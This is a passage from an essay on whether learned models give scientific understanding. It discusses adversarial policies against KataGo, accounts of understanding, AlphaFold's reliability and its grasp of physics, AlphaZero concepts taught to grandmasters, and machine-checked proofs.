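Finally, a score can partly reflect the skill of the people who wrote the software around the model. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness from Duke University whose designers had worked with three of the public games. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The Provider Adapter is less open to this objection because it preserves Astra's own reasoning and contains no strategy for the games. Its score measures the model and its memory system together, and OpenAI's customers also use the two together.

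### The Go programs that lost to a simple trick

Programs have played the board game Go better than the best humans since about 2017, but a superhuman record can hide serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and kept whatever worked. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat it.

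Its main trick was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring. KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. The trick also worked against other leading programs.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including extra training and a different architecture. Some stopped the original trick, but the researchers trained new opponents that beat every defended program.

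We would expect a human player with KataGo's record to notice a surrounded group, since beginners learn this early. But KataGo became strong by playing against itself, and such rings hardly ever came up in those games. Like the guarantee from a test set, its record applied only to the kind of game it came from, and an opponent can choose another kind.

KataGo's weakness does not show that Astra has a similar one. KataGo could fall for the trick repeatedly because its weights stayed the same from one game to the next, whereas Astra can change its approach based on what happened earlier in a game. But nobody designed the ARC-AGI-3 games by searching for situations in which Astra fails, so even a perfect average score could not rule such situations out.

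### Do the models understand?

Whether Astra plays well because it understands the games depends partly on what "understands" means, and Nguyen distinguishes three main accounts. On a behavioural account, understanding means being able to do the right things. By that standard, Astra understands the games to a high degree, and KataGo understood most of Go but not rings. This account doesn't support a separate category for deep learning models, because it applies the same standard to a person, a dog and a program. However, its conclusions depend on which behaviour people have tested, so it has all the same problems as scores.

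Functional accounts also require the right internal organisation, such as a model of the situation that the system uses to plan. ARC Prize found some evidence of this in Astra's notes, which recorded objects, positions, rules and planned moves in a compact algebra-like code. In the Standard harness, these notes were Astra's main way of carrying conclusions from one move to the next, so they are less likely to have been invented afterwards, as people's and models' explanations of their own actions can be. In a separate trial that let it run programs, Astra built a solver for a maze game and a tool that compared its predictions with what happened. It appears to have modelled the games in a functional sense, although nobody has traced its internal computation as Nanda and colleagues did for the adding network. A functional account would support a separate category only if learned models turned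 out to be organised in a way found nowhere else.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, develops a functional view. A system understands some property of a target if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, stable "bridge principles" link this model to the target, and the model supports reliable predictions. A regularity counts as real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a full list and predicts much better than chance. Understanding comes in degrees, and a system that has only memorised its examples has none.

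The adding network meets these conditions for addition modulo 113. Its circles are the internal model, and its first and last weights provide the bridge to the numbers. Freeborn concedes that networks have three faults. First, they often represent a subject in terms that do not match its natural variables, as this network does by combining cosines instead of adding whole numbers as people do. Second, they do not explicitly reduce a subject to simpler principles. Third, they unify it only weakly, relying on many fragments that each work locally instead of a few principles that work everywhere. Freeborn calls this fractured understanding.

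Fractured understanding would explain how a system can do brilliantly on one problem and fail on a similar one, as KataGo did. But it could also explain almost any mixture of success and failure after the fact, so it would be more useful if someone could identify the fragments first and predict where the system will fail. Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment, because one would have to ask first whether they understand language and then whether this gives them any understanding of the world. The account puts people and networks on a single scale, which counts against a difference in kind, but the faults in networks' understanding are a reason to test them differently from people.

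Grounding-based accounts require a system's internal states to get their meaning through connections to the world, such as perception and action. A model that has only processed text may fail this requirement however well it writes. ARC-AGI-3 is a hard case because Astra acts and observes the results, but it receives each grid as text and the games' world is tiny. If grounding requires a body, Astra does not understand the games. This would separate it from people and animals, but not from other artefacts such as libraries, which also lack bodies and don't require a new science.

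Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans reject the comparison with minds. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers each partly know, and a large model summarises and reorganises what millions of people have written. Farrell and colleagues think researchers should focus less on whether models are becoming intelligent agents and more on how they change society.

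Astra's results challenge the strongest version of this view. ARC-AGI-3 leaves out language and cultural symbols by design, and Astra worked out rules that nobody had explained to it, which is more than passing on other people's knowledge. A defender could answer that Astra learned its methods from human writing, including the algebra it uses in its notes, and from training tasks that people designed. But people also learn algebra from others and can still understand new problems. Farrell and colleagues could still be right about how models mostly affect society, which was their main concern.

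Of these positions, theirs most clearly rejects a separate category, since it holds that learned models are similar to many other systems. It is also an unusual form of the continuity view, because economics and sociology study those systems more than statistics and engineering do. For example, nobody designs the prices in a market one by one, and economists can often explain why prices rise without being able to trace how a particular price came about.

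## AlphaFold: learning about proteins from an opaque model

Scientists also use learned models to study other things in the world. The best-known example is AlphaFold, a series of neural networks from Google DeepMind that predict the shapes of proteins. It earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, although nobody can follow how it gets from a protein's list of building blocks to its shape. A biologist might ask whether to trust one of its predictions, whether the prediction explains anything about how proteins fold, or whether the model has learned the physics of molecules. Answering these questions requires very different amounts of knowledge about the model.

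### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, drawn from 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply from a gene, but measuring the shape is slow. They often have to grow a crystal of the protein and work out where its atoms are from how the crystal scatters X-rays.

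In principle, physics determines a protein's shape. Small proteins, at least, settle into the arrangement with the lowest free energy, a quantity that combines the energy of the forces between atoms with the effects of random motion. But nobody can check every arrangement. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes, yet many real proteins fold in under a second. *Partition Function Zeros and Heat Capacity Decomposition Reveal HP Protein Foldability* gives the widely accepted explanation that evolved proteins have a funnel-shaped energy landscape. It adds that scientists have not yet fully established a theory of folding from basic physical principles.

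AlphaFold doesn't use such a theory. The software first searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together from species to species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed as well. The network combines these clues with patterns learned from the public archive of measured structures. *AI-driven insights into protein misfolding and innate immunity in neurodegenerative diseases* notes that it does this without an explicit formula for energy. It outputs coordinates for the atoms and a confidence score for each part of the chain.

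AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how a protein binds other molecules, including small ones such as drugs, which biochemists call ligands. It starts from random positions for the atoms and removes the randomness step by step. Other groups have built similar programs, and researchers call them all co-folding models.

The related sequences can greatly affect AlphaFold's confidence in a prediction. *In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences* describes a simulated protein whose fold does not occur in known natural proteins. AlphaFold 3's average confidence in its prediction for this protein rose from 41.6 to 95.9 out of 100 when the researchers supplied an alignment of related sequences from the simulation.

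### Whether to trust a prediction

The main test of such programs is a blind competition called CASP, which has run every two years since 1994. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes experimenters have measured but not yet published, and teams predict the shapes. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and researchers regard scores of about 90 as comparable with experiment. The blind format matters because many other tests overlap with the training data. *Cross-docking and redocking reveal distinct determinants of success* compared programs on 69 structures of one much-studied protein with ligands attached, and AlphaFold 3's training data included 56 of them.

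Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues also checked AlphaFold's predictions against the raw data from crystals. Many matched remarkably well, but some differed from the data even where AlphaFold's confidence score was very high. The team recommended treating predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, is its estimate of how well its prediction would score in a comparison with the real structure, based on distances between nearby atoms. Suppose four predicted distances are wrong by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5 ångströms (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom). One is right to within 0.5 Å, two to within 1 Å, three to within 2 Å and three to within 4 Å. The average of 25%, 50%, 75% and 75% is about 56%, so the comparison gives a score of 56. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding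 learn the physics*, give the usual interpretation that a pLDDT above 70 means the backbone of the chain is probably right, and one above 90 means the prediction should agree closely with experiment.

AlphaFold's confidence score is useful, but it comes from the same trained system as the prediction and can go wrong in the same way. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) found that AlphaFold's confidence measures identified the most accurate structure no more than 35% of the time. The measures also rose and fell with the quality of the best matching structure in the training data.

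None of these checks requires anyone to look inside the network. Doboszewski and Elder connect this way of establishing trust with computational reliabilism, the view that researchers may believe an algorithm's results if it produces trustworthy results most of the time.

Ratti describes more precisely what scientists have and lack in such cases, using an idea of epistemic control adapted from debates about autonomous weapons. It has two conditions, each of which a method can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Tracking requires that the method conforms to the standards of its field and that scientists can establish this. Tracing requires that some scientist can understand, in the field's own terms, how the method reached its result. The standard laboratory technique for copying DNA meets both conditions, while AlphaFold meets the first fairly well and the second poorly. AlphaFold also supports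 Humphreys's pessimism less than one might expect, because its output is a list of atomic positions that biologists can compare directly with a measurement, even though people may be unable to translate the network's internal representations into their own terms.

A scientist can decide whether to trust an AlphaFold prediction without understanding the network's weights. They do need to know which data the network trained on, which kinds of protein it has passed blind tests on, and whether their own protein is one of those kinds.

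### Link uncertainty

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a lack of evidence connecting a model to the world usually limits what people can learn from it more than opacity does. Her first example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two types of people live on a grid, and anyone who finds that more than 70% of their neighbours are of the other type moves to an empty square. The board ends up segregated. Nobody needs to follow each move, or know how a programmer coded the model, to learn that mild preferences could produce segregation. But the model explains why real cities are segregated only if there is evidence that such preferences drive people's moves. Sullivan calls a lack of this evidence "link uncertainty". While it remains high, a model can show only how something might come about.

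Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, so she thinks this network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical conditions from health records. It was unexpectedly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups. This suggests to Sullivan that the network's predictions partly reflected doctors' decisions to order tests.

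The remaining network guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. With five pictures of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women on a standard measure. Its developers took this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, but the network also relied on grooming and on how people pose for such photographs. Sullivan concludes that it gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from. Since the networks are equally opaque, she thinks the strength of the link explains why they differ in the understanding they provide.

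One weakness of the comparison is that dermatologists already had most of the understanding in the mole case before anyone trained a network. Sullivan anticipates this worry and replies that a model can still contribute to explanations once the link is secure. But Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that her claim holds only for a weak notion of understanding. They argue that if understanding requires an explanation, not knowing how a network works does limit what people can understand with it.

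Michael Tamir and Elay Shech think that analysing a network's hidden layers can improve understanding of the phenomenon it models. They also find "link uncertainty" ambiguous, because it can refer to a failure of evidence about the world or a failure in how the model represents the world. In her reply, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan argues that scientists can gain understanding from machine learning as they can from other modelling. She grants that data drive machine learning models, whereas theory or a hypothesis drives traditional ones.

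In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2025) makes the objection that fits AlphaFold best, which is that Sullivan overstates how much learned models explain. A network may capture a real connection between two things while scientists remain ignorant of its causes. Jensen calls this ignorance mechanism uncertainty. On this view, learned models are phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without its mechanism, as Kepler's law did before Newton.

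For ordinary proteins, CASP has removed much of the doubt about whether AlphaFold's predictions match real structures. But a biologist who has the predicted shape still doesn't know what path the chain took to reach it. A theory of folding has to come from other research or from working out what the network learned, and only the second requires understanding the network.

A predicted shape can still help explain what a protein does. In sickle-cell disease, one changed amino acid leaves a sticky patch on the surface of haemoglobin, so the molecules clump together. That explanation needs an accurate structure, but would be just as good if the structure had come from a neural network instead of a crystal.

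### Opaque models as a source of hypotheses

Terwilliger's advice fits an argument by the philosopher Eamon Duede. Philosophers of science distinguish how scientists arrive at an idea from how they justify it. Duede argues that opacity does little harm when scientists get only the idea from a network and justify it by other means.

In one of his examples, from the mathematics of knots, researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic property of a knot from its geometric properties. The network did much better than chance, which suggested a connection mathematicians had not known about. The researchers found which inputs mattered most and used them to guess a formula. Their first guess was false, but they proved a corrected version, and anyone can check the proof without trusting the network.

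Biologists can likewise take a shape predicted by AlphaFold as a reason to try one experiment before another. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that researchers have found new ligands of similar number and quality whether they searched with AlphaFold 2 models or measured structures. This is good evidence because the candidates were tested in the laboratory.

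But Duede's argument depends on how well researchers later test the prediction. DeepMind has released more than 200 million predicted structures, and experimenters will never measure most of them. Anyone who uses an unmeasured structure without a further experiment is still relying on AlphaFold's track record.

### Has the model learned the physics?

There is some reason to think AlphaFold 3 has learned some physics. When told which pocket to use, it puts a ligand in the right position over 93% of the time on one benchmark, compared with about 60% for an older program based on physical forces. *Can We Extract Physics-like Energies from Generative Protein Diffusion Models?* explains that a model trained to remove noise learns something like a force field, since its corrections push atoms towards more probable arrangements. But the probable arrangements may just be the ones common in the archive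 of known structures. *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* examines complexes in which related sequences should give no clue about which parts touch. AlphaFold 3 predicted many of them almost perfectly, but it was significantly more accurate when its training data contained a similar complex.

Masters and colleagues tried to distinguish between the two possibilities by altering proteins in ways that evolution would not. The protein CDK2 has a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The researchers changed the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP. In one version they replaced them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the attractions that hold ATP in place. In another they used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings fill the pocket. They also replaced each amino acid with one very different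 in size and polarity.

With glycine, AlphaFold 3 and three other co-folding models left ATP in essentially its usual position. With phenylalanine, two of them still put it entirely inside the pocket, and the others kept it close by. Some of the structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The researchers then made the same kinds of change to 285 other complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Where its confidence was above 80, it had placed 78% of ligands correctly in the unaltered proteins. After the changes, it still put 42% to 52% in the original position.

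They also simulated the physical forces in some of these systems. ATP was in the pocket 61% of the time in the original CDK2, 42% with glycine, and never with either of the other changes. The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because ATP might really stay in the pocket, but the results for the other two changes are much stronger evidence. The researchers did not simulate the 285 complexes, so the claim that the ligand should leave in those cases rests on chemical judgement.

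A model that reacts to a change isn't necessarily right either. When Masters and colleagues attached a methyl group to glucose, which makes it harder to bind, the model Chai-1 moved it out of the binding pocket at once. They describe this as the expected response, but in their own simulation the altered glucose stayed bound 81% of the time. With two methyl groups, it stayed bound 6% of the time.

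They suggest that the failures occur because the database search probably finds the same related proteins after a few changes to a sequence, so much of the model's input stays the same.

Feldman and colleagues made much larger changes to 200 proteins. Even after they replaced 40% of the amino acids with ones chosen to be disruptive, AlphaFold 3 on average predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. They compared these predictions with AlphaFold's predictions for the unmutated proteins, not with experiments, so the result is more direct evidence that AlphaFold is insensitive to mutations than that its predictions are wrong. Their strongest cases are 15 proteins that experiments have shown can switch to a different fold. Mutations in the regions responsible for the switch made little difference to the predictions. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein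 Structure* (2026) compares predictions with measured structures and finds that AlphaFold 3 and a similar model, Boltz-2, predict the effects of single mutations with limited accuracy, especially for the most disruptive mutations.

Physics also determines how often a protein takes each of its shapes. If shape 2 has a free energy higher than shape 1 by ΔG, then at temperature T their probabilities have the ratio

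p₂/p₁ = e^(−ΔG/kT)

where k is Boltzmann's constant. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, developed a way to measure these probabilities in Boltz-2, including those of very rare shapes. Chignolin, a tiny designed protein, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, which corresponds to a ΔG of about 0.2 kT. Boltz-2 left the folded shape only 0.0025% of the time, which corresponds to about 10.6 kT. It knew the right shape but made it far too stable, and Hasyim found wrong proportions in nearly every case.

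Boltz-2 did more than memorise its training data, though. For EF-Tu, a bacterial protein that opens and closes, it produced a half-open shape absent from that data. A real intermediate should be at a local energy minimum. This shape was at one under one standard set of formulas for the forces between atoms but not under another, so the evidence that it is a real intermediate is suggestive but incomplete.

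These models have probably learned some regularities that follow from physics, but they do not apply them reliably to proteins unlike those they trained on. Scientists could discover this without understanding the networks, because one clear failure refutes a general claim. Showing that a model has learned the physics would be harder, because it would require success across many unfamiliar cases and preferably an account of the internal calculation, like the one Nanda and colleagues gave for addition.

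### Building a model without a theory of its subject

Termine, Ratti and Facchini argue in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* that people can build a learned model with almost no theory of its subject. By theory they mean a field's explanatory models and laws, as well as its background assumptions and vocabulary. The same training procedure fits a curve to data about proteins, patients or anything else. They agree that scientists need theory to *use* the model. If they are right, machine learning differs from traditional modelling in how much theory it takes to build a model, which supports the view that it is a separate category.

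AlphaFold 2 is an awkward example for them because its designers built in a lot of knowledge about evolution and the geometry of amino acids. AlphaFold 3 is a better example because its designers removed special rules about chemical bonds and a penalty for overlapping atoms and unrealistic bond lengths and angles, and relied less on related sequences.

Leaving out chemistry can lead to errors. The antibiotic aurodox has 11 places where its atoms could be arranged in either of two mirror-image forms, and Hasyim found that Boltz-2 typically got five of them wrong. Boltz-2's developers offer an optional correction that enforces the right form, but he had not switched it on. So even if people can build such a model without chemistry, they may have good reason to include some. Termine and colleagues themselves want the debate to move on to whether machine learning *should* use theory.

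### Artefacts or real properties?

A model may also rely on patterns that people cannot see. Researchers have altered photographs imperceptibly so that a network mistook a dog for a cat, for example. They then trained a new network on the altered photographs, using the first network's mistakes as labels. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The invisible patterns must therefore have carried real information about dogs and cats.

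The philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether such patterns are real properties of things, which science ought to study, or artefacts of the way networks process data. Predictive success does not settle this, because artefacts can be informative too. For example, someone can use a flare in a photograph to work out where the sun was, as long as they know it comes from the camera's lens and don't mistake it for an object in the sky.

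The paired changes in protein sequences are hard to see by eye, but they are reassuring because biologists know why they occur and can check in a measured structure whether the two positions touch. The tendency to leave ATP in its usual pocket is less reassuring because it reflects a true regularity in the archive that no longer holds once someone alters the pocket.

Buckner's question also limits Sullivan's argument. She recommends gathering more evidence about the link between a model and the world, and scientists can often do this for a prediction as a whole without examining the model's inner workings. But to find out whether a particular hidden pattern is an artefact, they first have to identify it, which requires understanding at least part of the model.

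## AlphaZero's chess concepts: can people learn what a model knows?

A biologist can use AlphaFold's predictions without knowing what the network has learned. Some researchers want to teach people what such models have learned. The clearest attempt so far used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess better than any person. Mathematicians face a related problem on a much larger scale, because AI models now write proofs that a computer can check but hardly anyone can follow.

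### Looking for ideas that people lack

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in the model's internal values. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses but people don't.

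AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue. The search therefore leaves a record of the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and of worse lines that it considered. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept usually explains the preference. To find it, they looked for a list of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, such that

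v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of values in one layer of the network after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a worse line. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a layer has three values. Along the preferred line they are (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 5, 1), and along the worse line they are (1, 5, 2) and then (1, 6, 1). The weights (1, 0, 0) give 2 and 3 for the preferred line and 1 and 1 for the worse line, so the first value alone separates them. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

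Most lists of weights found this way are useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether a concept was teachable. They collected positions in which it applied, trained an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero on some of them, and checked whether it then chose the full program's moves more often on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested whether the concept was new. They tried to rebuild each list of weights from patterns in AlphaZero's own games and from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept it only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games matched it better. This removed another 27.1%. If that is a share of what the first filter left, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived.

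"New" here means that a concept is missing from a sample of human games. This is a weaker claim than saying no human player knows it, because a grandmaster might understand an idea but never risk it in a game.

In one of the resulting positions, White has an attack against the Black king, and most players would continue by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and starts to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

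### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the test. Each first tried to solve a set of positions. Next came positions with AlphaZero's moves shown, but with no explanation in words. Finally the players tried to solve new positions that used the same concepts. A player's score was the share of positions in which they found AlphaZero's choice. The preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives these scores:

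| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The gains range from 6 to 42 percentage points, but each comes from a small number of positions. The percentages fit tests of 12 positions for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean the first player solved five more positions than before and the fourth solved one more. If the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve in one of 16 such studies, on average.

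All four players received the teaching, so there was no untaught group for comparison, and practice alone may have helped. By the final round the players also knew that the natural-looking move was often wrong, and they could have gained points by distrusting it without learning any particular concept. A second group that saw solutions based on unrelated concepts would have helped rule this out. Schut and colleagues call the human study "preliminary" and present it as a proof of concept.

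It is also hard to say what the players learned. Their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans, but nobody tested whether they could state the idea behind a plan. On de Regt's view, understanding means being able to see roughly what follows without calculating it, so a player who finds the right plan in an unfamiliar position has some understanding. Strevens's standard, grasping a correct explanation, is harder to apply because the researchers have no explanation in words to compare with the players' own.

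Chess suits this kind of study unusually well. Each game has a result, so everyone can agree that AlphaZero is the better player and treat its choice as the right answer. Few other subjects can be scored this way, though mathematics has a stronger test in proof.

### Checking a proof

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) repeats the definition of a formal proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or a statement Q that follows from two earlier ones, "P" and "P implies Q". A computer can check such a proof without any information about what P and Q mean.

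Lean, a programming language, lets people and AI models write proofs that a computer can check in this way. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks the proofs. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The kernel is conventional software and checks a proof the same way whether a person or a neural network wrote it, so people can trust the result without understanding the network.

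OpenAI posed about 4,000 math problems to an unreleased model and, on 6 October 2026, published 722 of the resulting manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that those without them could contain errors. About half the results had not been fully verified, according to a company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

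The warning was justified. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Lean reliably catches mistakes like this, which tired human referees miss.

### What the check leaves out

Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but a person still has to check that the conclusion means what people think it means. For example, Lean's main library of mathematics defines any number divided by zero as 0. This is convenient for programmers, but a formula with a fraction can then be true in Lean where the textbook formula has no meaning. A reader has to know such conventions to interpret a theorem correctly.

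A correct Lean proof of a correct statement may still not match the paper published with it. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team compared the two and found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written argument. Hansen thinks that the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, Lean has verified only the proof in the code, and nobody has checked by machine the written proof that mathematicians had spent a month trying to follow.

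Many mathematicians' complaints about the October release were more about understanding than errors. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes how a senior colleague of its writer found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague tried to read the paper and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, shared its statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

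Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that one of the results would have instantly won a person the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. More than two dozen winners of that medal had already signed an open letter warning that the AI companies' race to solve problems threatened to undermine the purpose of mathematics.

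### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers and may be the most famous problem in mathematics. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that he published four pages on his website and an archive of 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

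Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* puts the proof at roughly 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day. But nobody has to read all of it to know what it proves, because the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state. A mathematician can check those lines and the definitions they depend on, and the kernel can check the rest.

In late October OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another famous problem, on the theory behind particle physics, in 1,147 pages. The company has left a committee of five physicists to decide what to do with the proof. Until the committee publishes it, outsiders can neither check that the result is true nor learn why.

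### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians first argued about proofs of this kind in the 1970s. By the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the proof to checking nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. The check took a computer more than 1,000 hours, and no person could repeat it by hand.

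Thomas Tymoczko's *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) argued that anyone who accepted Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem had changed what "proof" means. Until then, a proof was something a mathematician could survey, reading it through and seeing that it worked. Part of Appel and Haken's argument was a report of what happened when a computer ran, which is the kind of evidence an experiment provides. Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian called Simon, who proves many theorems that people can check and then starts announcing others without proof. People come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought "the computer says" has the same logical form, although people have much better grounds for trusting computers.

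In *Computer Proof*, Paul Teller (1980) replied that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On his view, the computer gave mathematicians a new way of checking proofs but did not change the concept of proof. Later work supported Teller on the practical question. By 2005 Georges Gonthier had written the whole argument in Coq, an older program of the same kind as Lean. Trust in the theorem still depended on a machine, but no longer on Appel and Haken's own software.

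In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, takes a position close to Tymoczko's. He believes results that Lean has checked, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. By his standard, he does not know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

The four-colour case is evidence against treating machine-written proofs as wholly new, because decades before deep learning people had to decide whether to accept a proof too long for anyone to check by hand. But Appel and Haken designed their argument and could explain why checking those arrangements was enough. When a model also designs the argument, perhaps no one can give even that outline until someone has studied the proof.

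### What Thurston wanted from a proof

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston thought that people quarrelled over the four-colour theorem because they wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result, and that the quarrel had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He argued that mathematicians should measure their progress by how far they advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is one way to advance it.

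Thurston had learned this partly from a mistake. As a young man he quickly proved striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of splitting a space into thin layers. He expected others to build on them. Instead, people left the subject, and mathematicians advised students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". His papers were hard to follow without background that few readers had, and they left little credit for others to earn. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his way of thinking, and that field grew.

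This is one mathematician's account of his own career, but it gives a reason to take the reaction to the 722 manuscripts seriously. If one person could drive others out of a field by proving theorems faster than they could absorb them, a model that does the same across most of mathematics might do more damage. The account also suggests a remedy, putting as much effort into explaining results as into proving them. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops for this purpose and to explain results better in future releases.

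### Physics that physicists cannot follow

Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, thinks his subject will probably soon have the same problem, with computers finding solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he doesn't think it is inevitable, since tools, which might themselves use AI, could break a solution into pieces small enough for people to manage. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises his argument from an excerpt of Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution* that MIT Technology Review published on 30 November.

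Mathematicians need intermediate results that mean something on their own, are few enough to remember, and are useful in other problems. Small steps alone won't be enough. A student could follow each tiny step of a Lean proof, but 17 million lines of them are still incomprehensible. An AI tool might find such intermediate results, but someone would have to test whether people understand more after reading them.

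According to 72news.ru, another outlet that summarised the excerpt, Been Kim, one of the researchers in the AlphaZero study, showed in 2018 that popular methods for interpreting networks did not explain how those networks work. She then gave up trying to describe whole networks and set out instead to pass on at least part of what they know. She borrowed the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from material just beyond what they could manage without help. The study's filter for teachable concepts served a similar purpose, but with a weaker network as the student.

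Huckins's excerpt also gives reasons to doubt that the method will work in science. Science has no obvious counterpart to a chess puzzle. A chess player can win with a move without explaining it, but a physicist who could solve problems and not tell colleagues how would probably be dissatisfied. Kim accepts that scientists may learn nothing from complex networks in this way, but thinks it is urgent to try.

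### Knowing that a result is true

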